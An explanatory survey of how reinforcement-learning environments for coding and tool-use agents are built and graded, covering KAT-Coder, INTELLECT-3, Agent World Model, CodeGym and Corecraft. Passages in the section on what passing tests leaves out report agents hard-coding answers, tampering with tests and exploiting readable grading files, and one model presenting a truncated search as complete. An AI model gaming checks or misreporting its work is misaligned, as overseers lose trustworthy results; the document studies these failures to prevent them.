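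### From an old bug fix to an environment

Suppose a programmer fixed the bug in auth.ts a year ago. The project's history contains the code from just before the fix, the fix itself, and the tests added with it. To make an environment, a developer restores the earlier code and builds a container image, a snapshot of a machine with that code and the language version and libraries it needs. The agent receives a description of the bug but has no access to the new tests. It works in a sandbox started from the image. After it submits its change, the environment adds the tests and runs them.

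Two kinds of test decide the reward. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass after the repair. Pass-to-pass tests already passed and must still pass, so an agent can't earn the reward with a repair that breaks other features they cover. According to *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), Kuaishou's pipeline, AutoBuilder, applied both conditions and produced 30,000 verified tasks from more than 8,000 repositories.

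Much of the work is getting old code to run. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which covers the next version of the model, describes Kuaishou's AutoBuilder system, in which one agent writes an installation script and a second agent runs it and sends back the errors. Templates for each language and a library of earlier successes raised the build success rate from 16.5% to 57.2%. The team built over 100,000 environments in 12 languages. A test command can finish without an error because it found no tests to run, so AutoBuilder reads the detailed test results. It accepts an environment only if more than 90% of the expected tests appear and repeated runs give the same results.

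The team also rewrites the task description, since real bug reports are often vague or don't match the change the project eventually accepted. It deletes the version history from the sandbox so that an agent can't look up the fix.

Many tasks are still broken at this point. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, a company post from July 2026, describes two checks that need no model. The first runs the tests on the untouched code, where they must fail. The second applies the reference fix, after which they must pass, with up to ten retries to tell unreliable tests from broken ones. The losses varied enormously between public datasets:

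| Dataset | Tasks before checks | Tasks after checks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench-V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

Some Multi-SWE tasks counted as solved with no edits, so an agent would have earned a reward for doing nothing. Prime Intellect dropped whole programming languages from SWE-rebench-V2 because their images didn't work.

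A sound task can also be too easy or too hard to teach anything, because GRPO gets no signal from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. For its search tasks, Kuaishou had a model try each question eight times and dropped the questions it answered correctly every time or never. Eight failures in a row are common on tasks the model can occasionally solve, so this filter also discards many tasks that are hard but not impossible.

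### Why so much of the training is on software

Software tasks suit this training partly because they are plentiful. For supervised fine-tuning, Kuaishou's team collected over 2 million samples from hundreds of thousands of GitHub repositories, and treated a project's acceptance of a change as evidence that the change was correct. Tests are also easy to run and need no human judge. A software task involves most of the skills needed for a long chain of tool calls, including searching, editing, reading errors and trying again, and a developer can reset everything by starting a new container.

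Web design is much harder to grade than tasks with tests, because a page can load without errors and still look terrible. For KAT-Coder-V2, Kuaishou had professional designers score generated pages on qualities such as layout, colour and animation, but this is far too slow for grading thousands of attempts an hour.

### KAT-Coder's four stages

*KAT-Coder Technical Report* (Zhan, Deng et al., 2025) describes the first KAT-Coder, which Kuaishou introduced in October 2025. Its mid-training used about 20 billion tokens of GitHub issues, proposed changes and code diffs. The team also added reasoning written by other open models, simulated trajectories that alternate between plans, actions and observations, and instructions with constraints that a program can check.

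The next stage was SFT on more than a million samples in over 20 programming languages. Some of the samples came from early KAT-Coder models running in coding products such as Claude Code and Cline. Such sessions contain many failed tool calls. The team masked these calls out of the loss, much as developers mask tool output, so that the model wouldn't learn to imitate them, but left them in the context so that it could learn to recover from mistakes.

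The third stage, reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), sits between imitation and ordinary RL. The model makes its own attempts, but the training system compares them with several reference trajectories, corrects those that stray, and cuts off and restarts those that stray too far. It then scores the corrected attempts using rules, and GRPO turns the scores into advantages. Kwaipilot's *KAT-Dev*, which describes a smaller open model from the same Kuaishou team, says that human engineers annotated the reference trajectories.

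In the final stage, agentic RL, the model works without those references. GRPO gives the same total weight to a task that the model solves once in eight attempts and one that it solves seven times in eight. Zhan and colleagues wanted to favour the harder task, so they multiplied the advantages in group $i$ by

$$\alpha_i = 1 + \lambda\,(D_i - \bar{D})$$

where $D_i$ is the share of attempts that failed, $\bar{D}$ is the average of that share over the batch, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Take $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\bar{D} = 0.5$ as an illustration. The hard task's total weight rises from 5.29 to 6.28, and the easy task's falls to 4.30. A second factor gives more weight to attempts in which the model was less certain of its choices. Neither factor helps when every attempt fails, since the advantages they multiply are all zero.

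The finished model solved 73.4% of SWE-bench Verified in the Claude Code harness, compared with 72.7% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

### KAT-Coder-V2: five experts in many harnesses

Kuaishou built KAT-Coder-V2 (March 2026) by training the first model further. The team trained five expert models, one each for software engineering, web page design, the command line, web search and general skills. Each expert had its own SFT and RL because, according to *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report*, training signals from different kinds of task often conflict. The team then merged the experts into one model through on-policy distillation, which DeepSeek V4 also uses.

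All five used KwaiEnv, a system that keeps the dataset, sandbox, harness and verifier separate so that developers can combine them freely. It can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. KwaiEnv intercepts the messages between a harness and its model at the network level, so it can record trajectories from almost any coding agent without changing the agent's code.

The team then expanded the RL data in three directions, to more than 100,000 samples. To increase task complexity, it had a leading closed model attempt the tasks and kept only those that made even this model reflect or revise its work. To improve what it calls intent alignment, it paired each code change with several requests, from a detailed specification to a casual sentence that leaves much unsaid, because real users seldom write detailed specifications. To vary the harness, it ran the same tasks in Claude Code, OpenCode,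 Kilo Code and others, as well as in the simpler SWE-agent.

KAT-Coder-V2 also changed the unit that the RL update clips. Instead of clipping each token's probability ratio separately, Kuaishou multiplied the ratios of all the tokens in a turn and clipped the product:

$$r^{(n)} = \prod_{i \in \mathcal{T}_n} \rho_i$$

where $\mathcal{T}_n$ is the set of tokens in turn $n$. If each of 200 tokens becomes just 0.2% more likely, the turn as a whole becomes about 1.49 times as likely, beyond a typical limit of 1.2. The team says this gives finer credit assignment. But the advantage still comes from comparing whole attempts, so the formula alone can't tell a useful turn from a wasted one.

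### Which stage did the work?

Zhan and colleagues say every stage contributed but give only final scores, and *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* does the same. Neither report includes an ablation, which would compare results with and without one stage. Outsiders can't easily run that comparison on KAT-Coder-V2 or V2.5 because the weights aren't open, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code.

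Kwaipilot says that, for the smaller model, more practice with tools and long conversations during mid-training hardly raised scores on benchmarks such as SWE-bench but had a significant effect on the later SFT and RL. It gives no numbers for this. If the claim is right, testing a model straight after mid-training would understate the value of that stage. *daVinci-Dev* offers firmer evidence that mid-training data matters. With the same base model and harness, its recipe beat an earlier open one under two kinds of post-training, using less than half as many mid-training tokens.

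Kuaishou's Kwaipilot team made the open model *KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev* from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its results are the closest thing to a before-and-after test from Kuaishou. After SFT on 127,000 examples and then RL, the score rose from 64.4% to 69.4% on SWE-bench Verified and from 40.6% to 46.0% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set.

These gains are smaller than the difference between Kwaipilot's scores for the original Qwen model and Qwen's official ones, which was about 10 points on the SWE-bench sets. Kwaipilot attributes the difference to the harness version and to changes that Qwen's developers made to the test sets. That may be right, and comparing both models in one set-up is still better than mixing published scores. But a 5-point gain is hard to take at face value when a different set-up can change scores by 10 points. Kwaipilot also ran each model only once, and its comparison can't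 separate the effects of SFT and RL. The comparison also starts from a model that was already good at this work.

### INTELLECT-3, with the recipe published

Prime Intellect released the weights, training code and environments for INTELLECT-3 in November 2025. Its training, described in *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025), started from the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-4.5-Air has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of which are active for each token.

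Most of the tasks were problems the model answered in a single turn rather than agent tasks: 21,200 mathematics problems, 29,300 science questions, 11,600 logic puzzles and 8,600 programming problems. A search environment supplied 2,200 questions for RL. Two software environments gave the model a command line and an editor, with up to 200 turns to fix an issue before the project's tests ran. If a sandbox crashed, the training system ignored the attempt instead of counting it as a failure.

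SFT had two parts. The first used about 217 billion tokens of general chat and reasoning, mostly written by other models. The second added only 3.3 billion tokens, made up of 10,300 software examples, 116,000 tool-use examples and 38,400 examples that DeepSeek-R1 had generated in Prime Intellect's environments.

In each RL step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 256 tasks. This took 480 Nvidia H200 chips about 25 minutes, or roughly three chip-minutes per attempt. Long attempts would normally hold up the rest, so the system updated the model's weights while attempts were still in progress. A single attempt could therefore come from several versions of the model, and the system discarded any that came from more than eight. Without these mid-attempt updates, each step took more than twice as long. The whole project, including SFT and side experiments, used 512 chips for two months.

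Senghaas and colleagues plot benchmark scores that generally rise during RL and had not levelled off when training stopped, but they don't tabulate the scores from before RL. They mainly compare INTELLECT-3 with Z.ai's own finished version of the same base model. INTELLECT-3 scored higher on the mathematics competition AIME 2025 (88.0% against 82.0%), the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench (69.3% against 61.5%) and the science questions of GPQA Diamond (74.4% against 73.3%). The two companies used different data at every stage after the base model, so these gaps don't show how much RL contributed. None of the six benchmarks compared tests long chains of tool calls, and the team published no SWE-bench score, even though it had built two environments for that kind of work. The recipe is the most openly documented one here and a good guide to how such training is run, but it comes with almost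 no evidence of how much the training improves an agent.

### What anyone can now download

Prime Intellect opened its Environments Hub, a public collection of environments, in August 2025. The Decoder's *Prime Intellect launches an open platform for reinforcement learning environments* reports that the company did so because it believed environments were becoming the private property of large laboratories, which made it harder for open projects to compete. The company also offered cash for environments it wanted. By June 2026 the Hub held more than 2,500 environments from over 400 contributors, according to Prime Intellect.

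The July 2026 release combined about 365,000 tasks from 23 collections under one interface. About 198,000 are software tasks in more than 20 languages, 137,600 are search questions and 28,600 are command-line jobs. Other research groups made most of the tasks. Prime Intellect contributed the common interface, around 135,000 prebuilt images and the checks. Several collections had left their grading files where an agent could read them, and the company hid them until scoring.

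The total should be treated with caution, because the five cleaned datasets in the table above hold about 34,600 tasks, roughly a sixth of the software total, and the company says checking continues. The collections also include benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, which developers should keep for testing. Even so, starting to train models on software tasks now takes far less hardware. Prime Intellect trained GLM-4.5-Air on Scale-SWE tasks in two days with six machines, a tenth as many as it used for INTELLECT-3's RL.

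### What passing the tests leaves out

Tests can reject a correct fix because they often check details that aren't in the bug report, such as the exact wording of an error message or the name of an internal function. An agent that fixes the bug in a different but equally correct way then fails, and training discourages what it did. Prime Intellect points out that running the tests on the reference fix can't reveal this problem, since that fix passes its own tests by definition.

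*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes a partial remedy, which is to rewrite task descriptions so that they list the names and interfaces a solution must use. The team infers these from the reference fix and its tests. This makes grading fairer but the task less like a real request. KAT-Coder-V2's casual prompts have the opposite effect, because when a prompt specifies less, more solutions can satisfy the user but fail the tests.

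Bad work can also pass the tests. When Kuaishou's team replayed trajectories, it found that some successful ones used hard-coded answers, bypassed the project's own mechanisms or tampered with tests. Prime Intellect has seen agents exploit the grading in its own runs. It says hiding the files may not prevent this while grading happens in the sandbox where the agent worked, so it plans to move grading to a separate one. The experiments on Claude examine what else a model learns when such work is rewarded.

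Kuaishou's team audited early RL attempts and found that about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox rather than the agent. One type of bug gave the verifier wrong settings and flipped the reward in 6–7% of samples. If such errors occur independently, about 42% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one flipped reward. The team had spent considerable effort adjusting the RL algorithm before it found that these errors were making training unstable. Fixing the errors brought the overall error rate below 2%, and training collapses became about ten times rarer.

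Even an accurate test result doesn't show how the agent worked. When Kwaipilot trained the open model with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, training collapsed by the second epoch (pass through the tasks). The model had begun to make far too many tool calls in a single turn, occasionally more than 70, which filled its context. Penalties for excessive, failed and empty calls let training continue for ten epochs.

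For V2.5 itself, the team kept the tests as the main reward and added smaller ones. A judging model penalises attempts that never reproduce the bug or skip the relevant tests after a fix. Failed attempts can earn something for finding the right files, measured by a score that combines precision $P$ (the share of retrieved files that are relevant) with recall $R$ (the share of relevant files retrieved):

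$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

If two files matter, an agent that retrieves ten files, including both, scores 0.56, the same as an agent that retrieves only one of the two. The formula penalizes a missed file much more than an unneeded one. That seems sensible for debugging, but it is a choice a developer had to make.

### From one harness to another

An agent trained in one harness may come to depend on features specific to that harness. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* lists the format for tool calls, the order in which the harness arranges the history, and prompts that remind the model when to reflect and stop. Kuaishou varies all of these during training, and also renames tools and rearranges their arguments so that memorised patterns stop working.

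KAT-Coder-V2 scored 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, 74.8% in OpenCode and 72.8% in OpenClaw. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored lower outside Claude Code, with 80.8%, 75.0% and 75.7% in the same three harnesses. Most of KAT-Coder-V2's drop of nearly seven points therefore seems to come from the harnesses rather than from poor transfer. The scores fit Kuaishou's view that variety in training helps, but confirming it would require a comparison with a version trained in a single harness.

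Kwaipilot tested the open model on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in two harnesses, before and after the additional training. In Claude Code, the score rose from 29.2% to 49.4%, or 18 more of the 89 tasks. In Terminus-2, it fell from 34.8% to 32.6%, or two fewer tasks. A difference of two tasks is well within the noise of a single run, but a gain of 18 is hard to attribute to luck. The average rose from 32.0% to 41.0%, but that isn't good evidence of a general improvement at the command line, because all of the gain came from Claude Code.

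The model probably improved partly by getting better at using Claude Code. Kwaipilot noticed that another Qwen model kept calling an editing tool that the harness didn't offer. A model that stops making such errors will score higher without getting better at the underlying task. The team says it mostly followed the V2.5 recipe, but doesn't say which harnesses it used to train this model.

Skills can also transfer between set-ups that differ much more. Yang et al., in *Kimi-Dev*, trained a model in a fixed workflow, where a program decides the steps and the model only locates the fault, edits the code and reflects on its work. The model solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified in this workflow. After SFT on 5,000 agent trajectories, it solved 48.6%, about 12 points fewer, on single attempts as an agent choosing its own steps. The skills of locating and repairing faults apparently carried over well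 enough that a little extra training produced a working agent.

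## Agent World Model and Corecraft: many generated environments or one built by hand

Coding agents can train on tasks from open-source projects, but shops, banks and airlines keep their systems private and would not want an untrained agent to practise by issuing real refunds. To learn office and service work, an agent therefore needs an imitation of a company's software and records.

Two projects from February 2026 built such imitations in opposite ways. For Agent World Model (AWM), a language model wrote 1,000 small services for less than a dollar each. For Corecraft, the data supplier Surge AI worked with people who know the work to build one large imitation of a company. Both groups found that their models also improved on outside benchmarks. The AWM group attributes this to having many environments with reliable, code-driven state, while Surge AI attributes it to quality and realism.

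### How Agent World Model writes a service

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 for every stage of the pipeline in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. To create the scenarios, GPT-5 started from 100 popular website names and proposed further websites, apps and business tools until there were 1,000. A filter rejected news sites, search engines and other services that depend on their content, because a model can invent a believable hotel booking but not a useful news archive. The remaining services let users create, look up, change and delete records. One is a simplified Spotify with playlists, artists and a listening history but no music.

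GPT-5 then wrote ten tasks for each scenario to serve as requirements for the software, which had not yet been built. One Spotify task is to find the song "Blinding Lights" by The Weeknd and save it to an existing playlist called "Driving Vibes". GPT-5 used the tasks to work out which database tables the service needed, then filled the tables with sample records. Those records have to include the song and the playlist, or the task would be impossible.

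In the next stage, GPT-5 listed every tool with its arguments before writing the code behind them, because asking for the code straight away often gave inconsistent tools in the larger services. The Spotify imitation has 45 tools and about 2,400 lines of Python. It offers them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. When the agent adds a song to a playlist, the code writes a row to the database, so the song appears when the agent later requests that playlist.

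The last step was to create a verifier for each task. For the playlist task, it compares the database before and after the attempt and reports whether the song was added to the playlist. GPT-5 then judges the outcome from this report and the trajectory. The reward is 1 for a completed task and 0.1 for a partly completed one. A malformed tool call ends the attempt with a reward of −1.

Wang and colleagues give examples of why they use both the database check and the trajectory. One agent ran into an error, created a duplicate event and added a session to the duplicate. Every later call succeeded, but the database check showed that the original event hadn't changed. In another attempt, the trajectory showed that the agent had done what the user wanted, but the database looked the same before and after, so the check alone would have scored the attempt as a failure.

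The pipeline runs each piece of generated code and returns any error message to GPT-5, for up to five rounds. This catches code that crashes but misses code that runs without an error and does the wrong thing. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 review 100 of the services, it found bugs in 74, and the bugs blocked 14% of the tasks. During training, about 4% of attempts ran into an error in the environment.

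### What the generated services improved

Because their computing power was limited, Wang and colleagues trained on only 526 of the services, which had 3,315 tasks. They used GRPO to train three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each training step covered 64 tasks with 16 attempts at each, so 1,024 copies of the services ran at once.

They compared the results with the untrained models and with two other kinds of training. In one, GPT-5 played the part of the tools. The other used EnvScaler, a competing set of 191 generated environments, whose developers released no 14B model. The tests were version 3 of BFCL, the tau2-bench customer service benchmark, and MCP-Universe, which uses real online services for jobs such as navigation and financial analysis. All scores are percentages:

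| Benchmark | Model | Before training | GPT-5 as the tools | EnvScaler | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v3 | 4B | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.1 | 64.5 |
| | 8B | 53.8 | 52.5 | 36.8 | 65.9 |
| | 14B | 61.3 | 67.7 | – | 70.2 |
| tau2-bench | 4B | 15.8 | 13.7 | 29.0 | 22.6 |
| | 8B | 26.4 | 31.3 | 39.4 | 33.5 |
| | 14B | 36.7 | 31.4 | – | 39.0 |
| MCP-Universe | 4B | 6.2 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| | 8B | 6.7 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
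| | 14B | 8.4 | 10.6 | – | 12.3 |

AWM improved every model on every benchmark, but EnvScaler did better on tau2-bench. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the existing tasks EnvScaler was built from overlap with that benchmark. Some of AWM's gains are small in absolute terms. The percentages for MCP-Universe imply a test of 179 tasks, so the 4B model solved one more task than before and the 14B model solved seven more.

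The large gains on BFCL came mostly from single calls rather than chains of calls. The 8B model rose from 59.6% to 80.4% in one single-turn category and from 58.0% to 72.4% in the other, but only from 43.9% to 45.0% on conversations over several turns. The 4B model got slightly worse at those conversations, while the 14B model improved by about five points. Gains were also smaller on tasks that required more tool calls. The 8B model gained 26.7 points on the BFCL tasks requiring the fewest calls and 1.1 points on those requiring the most. On tau2-bench, the gain shrank from 9.3 points to 4.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that performance on hard tasks depends on the model's "intrinsic capabilities", meaning what it could do before this training.

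Part of the gain on simple tasks may also come from the test set-up. In training, the agent reached every service through the same two commands, one that lists the available tools and one that calls a tool by name. Wang and colleagues adapted the benchmarks to use those commands, which only the trained models had practised, much as Kwaipilot's model had apparently become familiar with Claude Code. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models trained with GPT-5 simulating the tools presumably used the same commands, and the two smaller ones hardly improved on BFCL.

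### Why code gives steadier feedback than a model playing the tool

Using a language model to simulate tools is an established shortcut. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), a reasoning model receives the tool descriptions and the conversation so far, and makes up the result of each call. Nobody has to write a database or keep a real service running. *CM2* (2026), which trains agents with checklist rewards, simulates its tools to avoid the engineering effort of maintaining real services. A simulator can also imitate a new tool from a description, although its outputs are still invented. Moonshot used simulated tools for Kimi K2.

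*ToolSpace* (2026) notes that the weakness of this method is inconsistency. A simulator without a database has to infer the current state from the conversation. If it overlooks the call that added "Blinding Lights", it returns the playlist without the song, and the agent may add it again or report a failure that never happened.

Such mistakes especially harm GRPO's comparisons between attempts. Suppose an agent follows the same correct plan in eight attempts and the simulator's errors ruin two of them. The six successes get an advantage of +0.58 each and the two failures get −1.73 each. If the agent wrote exactly the same text each time, the resulting updates would cancel out. In practice the wording differs a little between attempts, so training reinforces whichever wording happened to get good replies from the simulator.

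A bug in code usually does less damage. If it blocks all eight attempts, every advantage is zero, and the only harm is wasted computation. A bug that only certain calls trigger is worse, because the agent learns to avoid those calls. AWM gives a reward of 0 to an attempt that hits such a bug, whereas INTELLECT-3's training system ignored attempts whose sandbox had crashed.

Developers can make simulators more consistent. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), the simulator looks up similar earlier calls before it replies, so the same call in the same situation is more likely to get the same answer. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests simulators by comparing their replies with results that a program has verified.

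Simulation also costs more to run than to set up. An AWM training step has 1,024 attempts of up to 20 turns each, so simulating the tools could require about 20,000 model calls per step. AWM instead paid once for the code, then about $1.80 per step for GPT-5's judgements. When a model can write a working service for less than a dollar, simulation saves little on services that mostly store and retrieve records. It still makes sense for tools whose output is hard to generate with code.

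In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, code beat simulation in all nine comparisons. But they also trained the models on AWM's services with weaker verifiers, and those results suggest that much of the advantage comes from better grading, not from steadier replies. The averages over the three model sizes are:

| Training | BFCL v3 | tau2-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 26.3 | 7.1 |
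| GPT-5 as the tools | 58.6 | 25.5 | 7.6 |
| Code, graded from the trajectory alone | 57.6 | 24.4 | 9.3 |
| Code, graded by the database check | 60.2 | 24.7 | 6.7 |
| Code, graded from both | 66.9 | 31.7 | 10.1 |

A simulated service has no database to compare, so GPT-5 presumably judged those runs from the trajectory alone. Code-driven services graded the same way did no better on two of the three benchmarks. Only combining the trajectory with the database check produced clear gains. Differences of one or two points could easily be noise, but the gap of about nine points on BFCL between the two ways of using a judge is much less likely to be.

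The gains also depended on how much of the conversation was included in training. Wang and colleagues normally trained the model on the opening exchange and the three most recent turns, to match how it would later run. When they trained the 4B model on the full history instead, its BFCL score rose only from 54.9% to 55.4%. Training on the same 526 services could therefore add ten points or almost nothing, depending on the rest of the training setup.

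### CodeGym: practice without an office

If accurate grading matters this much, the environment may not need to resemble an office. In *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, Du, Gong and colleagues (2026) made tool tasks from programming exercises. A language model broke each exercise's solution into steps and turned them into tools, which the agent has to call one at a time instead of writing a program.

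In one exercise, the agent must find the number closest to a target in a sorted list it can't see. One tool returns the length of the list, which is five, and the target, which is 8. Another returns the entry at a position the agent chooses. The agent checks the third entry, which is 9, then the first and second, which are 2 and 5. Because the list is sorted, no entry after the 9 can be closer to 8, so the agent submits 9 and receives a reward of 1. A wrong answer would receive 0.

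Some of the generated tasks were unsolvable, so Du and colleagues had a model write ten programs for each environment, using only that environment's tools. They kept the environment if at least one program passed all the tests. They also required between 10 and 256 tool calls and at least four different tools, and dropped tasks that Qwen2.5-32B solved more than once in four attempts. This left more than 80,000 tasks in 13,000 environments. A solution takes 44 steps on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.5 steps on AWM's tasks.

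Training on these puzzles helped Qwen2.5-32B with very different tasks. Its score rose from 41.4% to 54.4% on the retail part of the original tau-bench and from 26.8% to 31.2% on the airline part. On ALFWorld, the text-based household game, it rose from 66.8% to 80.8%. Nothing in CodeGym involves customer service or household tasks, so the model can't have learned facts about those settings from it. After comparing trajectories, Du and colleagues think the model learned to plan further ahead before acting.

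Averaged over six benchmarks, the 32B model gained 7.3 points and the 7B model only 2.8. The 7B model made the most tool calls, largely because it kept repeating failed calls with the same arguments. The 14B model's score on tau2-bench fell by a point.

Du and colleagues argue that transfer requires RL, but their comparison supports a weaker claim. SFT on 10,000 successful trajectories from a stronger model raised the 32B model's average on the outside benchmarks from 42.3% to 47.9%. RL raised it to 49.6%, so SFT achieved about three-quarters of the gain. SFT on the programmed solutions lowered the average to 41.3%, even though it more than doubled the score on new CodeGym tasks. The choice of demonstrations therefore made a bigger difference than the choice between good demonstrations and RL.

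### Corecraft: one company in detail

*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a customer support job at Corecraft Computers, a fictional online shop for PC components. The environment contains more than 2,500 entities of 14 types, including customers, orders, products, support tickets, warranty policies and rules about which parts fit together. An average AWM service has only 129 records. The agent has 23 tools, which let it search orders, check whether the parts of a computer are compatible, update tickets and process returns.

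The records are deliberately untidy. Some timestamps conflict, some entries are incomplete, and a search returns at most ten results without indicating that there are more. Mehta and colleagues describe how GPT-5.2, when asked to find all the November orders for a product, got exactly ten, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the full list. Such tasks require the agent to notice when something is missing, which it would have little reason to learn with a tidy database.

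Experts wrote the tasks and a rubric of specific criteria for each one. One criterion might be that the answer identifies a power supply as too weak for the customer's graphics card. A judging model checks the answer against the criteria, and the reward in training is the share it meets. An answer that meets six of eight criteria earns 0.75 but counts as a failure in the reported pass rates, which include only answers that meet all eight. Partial credit is useful for GRPO because attempts that all fail can still earn different rewards.

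The group trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. It went through 1,000 tasks once, with 16 attempts at each. On 150 held-out Corecraft tasks, the pass rate rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, about level with GPT-5.1 at a high reasoning setting. The outside benchmarks also improved:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, one call | 91.5% | 93.5% |
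| BFCL, parallel calls | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% |

Toolathlon is the most demanding of these, with 108 tasks across 32 applications and an average of about 20 turns per task. The number of tasks the model solved in all three runs rose from 10 before training to 19 after. Its average number of turns also rose, from 27.9 to 33.2, which Mehta and colleagues interpret as more thorough exploration and checking.

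### How unfamiliar were the tests?

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of generalisation in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. A model may do well on new tasks in a familiar kind of environment, or in environments with different tools, states and goals. They say that most of the evidence for generalisation from RL is of the first, easier kind. In their early experiments, scores in unfamiliar environments fell while scores in the training environment rose.

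Corecraft's gain of 11 points is on new tasks in the same company. The retail part of tau2-bench has different data and tools, but the job is again to look up orders and apply an online shop's policies. Toolathlon is a better test, since it includes managing servers and grading coursework. Mehta and colleagues say the gains there were broadest on tasks structured like Corecraft's. However, they list scores by category only for the trained model, so readers can't check where it improved.

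AWM's services include shops and travel sites, so the retail and airline tasks in tau2-bench aren't entirely new to its models either. The customer conversations are new to them, because AWM's tasks don't include any. CodeGym's training tasks differ the most from the tasks its models are tested on.

In *TRACE*, Kang, Suresh and colleagues tested AWM independently by training a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in its environments. The model's score on the airline and retail parts of tau2-bench rose from 32.9% to 38.4%, or nine more of 164 tasks. Training directly in the benchmark's own environment raised the score to 37.8%, one task fewer than with AWM. At least with this amount of training, AWM's generated services, which were not designed for this benchmark, were as useful as the benchmark's own environment.

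Results on another of their tests, ToolSandBox, were less favourable. AWM's training raised the score, which gives partial credit for reaching intermediate steps, from 0.411 to 0.504, but the number of tasks with a perfect score rose only from 19 to 20 out of 129.

Kang and colleagues' own method reached 47.0% on tau2-bench. It compares the model's failures with its successes to identify the abilities it lacks, then generates environments for practising each one. These environments copy the benchmark's tools and policies, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would handle unfamiliar work. But it suggests that a developer who knows where the agent will work should generate environments that target the agent's weaknesses instead of adding more variety.

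### Number, variety or realism?

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes the number of environments as something developers can scale up, like model size. AWM's results appear to support this. Training the 4B model on 10 services made it much worse, 100 services brought substantial gains, and 526 brought more.

Corecraft seems to contradict that result, since training in a single environment improved every outside score. The number of tasks may explain the difference. Ten AWM services have at most 100 tasks in total. A full training run of 96 steps, with 64 tasks per step, would repeat each task about 60 times, which could lead the model to memorise them. With all 526 services, the model trains on each task about twice, and GLM 4.6 trained on each of its 1,000 tasks once. AWM's experiment increased the numbers of services and tasks together, so it can't show which helped.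 GLM 4.6 is also far larger than AWM's 4B model, and the CodeGym results suggest that larger models transfer more of what they learn.

The case for realism is weaker. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one text environment at a time and tested it in three others. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, helped more in a simulated science laboratory than training in ALFWorld's household did, even though the household is much more like the laboratory. Transfer correlated with how much information each observation contained and how hard the task was to plan. Four environments are very few for a correlation, but Liu and colleagues also tested the first factor directly by adding irrelevant details to the observations during training, and performance in other environments improved.

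On this view, Corecraft could work well because its records are numerous, connected and messy, and because its tasks take many steps. The believable PC shop setting would matter much less. CodeGym fits this explanation too, since it has long chains of calls in settings that don't resemble any workplace. Realism may still be the easiest way to get such complexity, because real companies produce conflicting records without anyone having to invent them. *Agent-World* (2026) tries to combine realism with a large number of environments by having agents collect real data from the web for 1,978 generated environments.

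The retail part of tau2-bench allows a rough comparison between AWM and Corecraft. AWM's 14B model scored 65.4% before training and 63.6% after, while GLM 4.6, trained in Corecraft, went from 68.7% to 76.1%. This favours Corecraft, but the 14B model trained for only 32 steps, GLM 4.6 is about 25 times as large, and Corecraft itself simulates an online retailer. A fair test would train the same model in both environments.

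Surge AI has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells training data and environments made by human experts. If generated environments work as well, customers have much less reason to pay for them. Wang and colleagues, who did their work at the data company Snowflake and the University of North Carolina, released their pipeline and environments for free, although they too benefit if their method looks better than its rivals. Despite Surge AI's interest, the improvement in GLM 4.6 is probably real. But it doesn't measure what the experts added. That would take a comparison with training on versions of Corecraft that have generated tasks, simpler rubrics or less complex records, which Mehta and colleagues leave to future work.

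## Airline customer service: rewards for the outcome, for each turn and by checklist

Agent World Model's results suggested that how an environment grades an attempt can matter as much as how well it imitates real software. In the airline customer service part of tau-bench, each task has one correct result, but a conversation can take dozens of turns to reach it. Developers can therefore reward the result, the individual turns, or the items on a checklist of what a good conversation should contain.

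### One conversation with an airline

A language model plays the customer, following written instructions that the agent never sees. The agent has the airline's policy, which states, for example, which bookings it may cancel, and tools connected to a database. In tau2-bench, the updated version of the benchmark, the database contains 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the agent has six tools that read the records and six that change them (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025, *τ²-Bench*).

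In one task, the customer wants to cancel two reservations and change a third, and keeps telling the agent that it is the most lenient agent they have ever spoken to. The agent has to look up the reservations, decide which requests the policy allows, and make only those changes. When the conversation ends, the environment compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. The agent gets a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

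A lookup doesn't change the database, so only calls that change records can directly cause a mismatch. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, estimate that each additional deviation in such a call cuts the odds of success on airline tasks by up to 92%. At that rate, one deviation would lower an agent's chance of success from 80% to about 24%.

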